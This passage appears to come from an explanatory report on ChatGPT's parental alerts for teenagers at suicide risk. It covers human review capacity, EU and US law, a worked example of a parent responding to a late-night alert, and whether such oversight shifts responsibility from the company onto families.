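A parent who finds a harmful reply can also report it to the company. This may be the most neglected task, because one report could protect many children, not just the one whose chat the parent read. Reporting also takes little skill, since the parent can describe what happened without knowing why. But a parent who relies on OpenAI's alerts will need the child's help, because the company won't provide the transcript.

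There is little evidence about what companies do with such reports. When Common Sense Media showed OpenAI its results from thousands of test prompts, the company updated a help page to mention the three-hour wait before alerts can start. That correction was small but useful. A single parent's complaint may have much less influence.

### How trained monitors compare

A crisis-line counsellor has a very different job from a parent reading chats. People who contact the line have chosen to ask for help, so serious cases are common, and the counsellor can ask questions when something is unclear. Much of the difference between the counsellor and the parent therefore comes from the task rather than the training. A parent gets some of the same advantages by waiting for an alert and then talking to the child.

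Some AI mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes, while OpenAI aims to send an alert within an hour. A phone call is also more likely than an email to wake somebody. Common Sense Media accepts that some difference is reasonable because ChatGPT is much larger, with more than a billion weekly users.

A rough calculation suggests that a company of OpenAI's size could employ enough people to review teenagers' conversations flagged for suicide risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.5 million people a week. If 5% of them are teenagers and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each (both numbers are invented), the work would take 12,500 hours a week, or about 310 full-time reviewers. If only a third of the flagged cases were real, it would take more than 900 reviewers.

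Employing reviewers doesn't guarantee careful review. The EDPS describes social media moderators who must judge flagged material within seconds, often without psychological support. OpenAI calls its reviewers "specially trained", but its guide for parents doesn't give their hours of training, caseloads or response times, so a parent can't tell how carefully they reviewed an alert.

### What the law requires

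The EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It also requires the system to be designed so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it.

These duties don't apply to parents, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. They can apply to schools, because the Act treats some educational uses as high-risk, including AI that decides admissions, grades pupils' work or detects cheating in exams. A teacher who oversees a grading system should therefore get training and the authority to overrule it. An ordinary homework chatbot isn't on the high-risk list, so a teacher who watches pupils' chats with one probably has no right to either. Yet this teacher seems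 to need them more if the chats include suicidal messages.

American law has focused more on what chatbots do than on notifying parents. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. As signed, the law didn't require companies to notify parents. The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, does require companies to notify parents, but only about collecting personal data from children under 13, so neither law guarantees that the parent of a suicidal 14-year-old will get an alert.

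### An alert at 11 p.m.

Suppose a mother gets a text message at 11 p.m. saying that her 14-year-old son may have written to ChatGPT about suicide or self-harm. The message doesn't quote him or give the time of the chat.

The company has already done the part it does best, noticing one message among millions when nobody else was reading. It could also phone the mother if she doesn't open the text, tell her when the chat took place, and keep the chatbot encouraging her son to get help. But it can't see whether he is asleep or in danger.

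The mother should go to her son now, because she can't tell from the alert whether this can wait until morning. She can find out in a minute by asking him directly whether he is thinking about killing himself. OpenAI advises parents to ask about immediate safety, listen without judgment and help the child contact a professional, a crisis line or someone they trust. If she demands to see his phone first, they will probably end up arguing about privacy.

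A parent doesn't have to grade her son's suicide risk herself. If he may act that night, she should call emergency services and stay with him. If she isn't sure, she can call a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, where someone with training can help her decide. She can also move medicines and anything else he might use to hurt himself out of reach. If he was only writing about a novel, she has lost a little time, and he knows she will help in a real emergency.

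The school can do almost nothing at 11 p.m., but if the mother calls the next morning, a counsellor can check on her son that day and ask his teachers whether they have noticed a change. The teachers may also know of a problem that his mother doesn't, such as a falling-out with friends.

A clinician can assess how serious the risk is and treat its causes. The mother doesn't need proof to make an appointment. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Screening for suicide risk in clinical practice* counts a parent's concern as enough reason to screen even children aged 8 to 11.

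One common step is to write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. But *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found no reduction in suicidal thoughts or attempts across five studies of young people who got safety planning on its own, so a family that is given only a plan has reason to ask about further treatment. They may have to wait for it, since people who took the Dutch course reported that help was hard to find.

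Alerting a parent fails if the parent is part of the danger. Common Sense Media's testers invented a 14-year-old girl who told ChatGPT that her abusive father would kill her if it contacted him. A teenager can link to only one parent, so if a girl in her position is linked to her father, the alert goes to him. Only a trained reviewer who has read the chat can prevent this.

### Whether this shifts responsibility to families

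Critics of human oversight argue that it can be used to excuse a faulty product. EDPS warns that adding a person shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability, and that companies may test a system less thoroughly if they expect somebody to catch its mistakes. Its examples include the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a television show, but investigators also found that Uber's design hadn't done enough to keep the driver attentive. A chatbot company could similarly blame a parent who switched on alerts but missed the warning signs.

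Whether it is fair to blame a parent for missing a harmful conversation depends on what the parent could have known and done. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they have power over it, know enough about the situation and control their own actions. A parent who got no alert and couldn't open the chat lacked the knowledge and so isn't to blame, but one who read a clear alert and ignored it met all three conditions. By this standard, a company can't make parents responsible for its chatbot just by giving them a settings page.

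Parents know their child in a way no filter does, which is a good reason to involve them once something has raised a concern. If a boy writes about going up to the roof, for example, a parent can tell whether he wants to look at the stars. But knowing him doesn't help the parent find one worrying message in 500 chats, or be awake to read it at 3 a.m. It therefore makes sense to ask parents to interpret alerts and talk to their children, while companies remain responsible for detection.

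Parents also can't fix some failures, because they can't rewrite the chatbot's replies. Common Sense Media reported that, after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, the chatbot failed to offer a crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists thought it should.

Relying on families also protects children unequally. If a teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's, no adult gets an alert, and teenagers with unlinked accounts may well have the least support at home. Their main protection is the chatbot's own behaviour, unless a friend or teacher notices that something is wrong.
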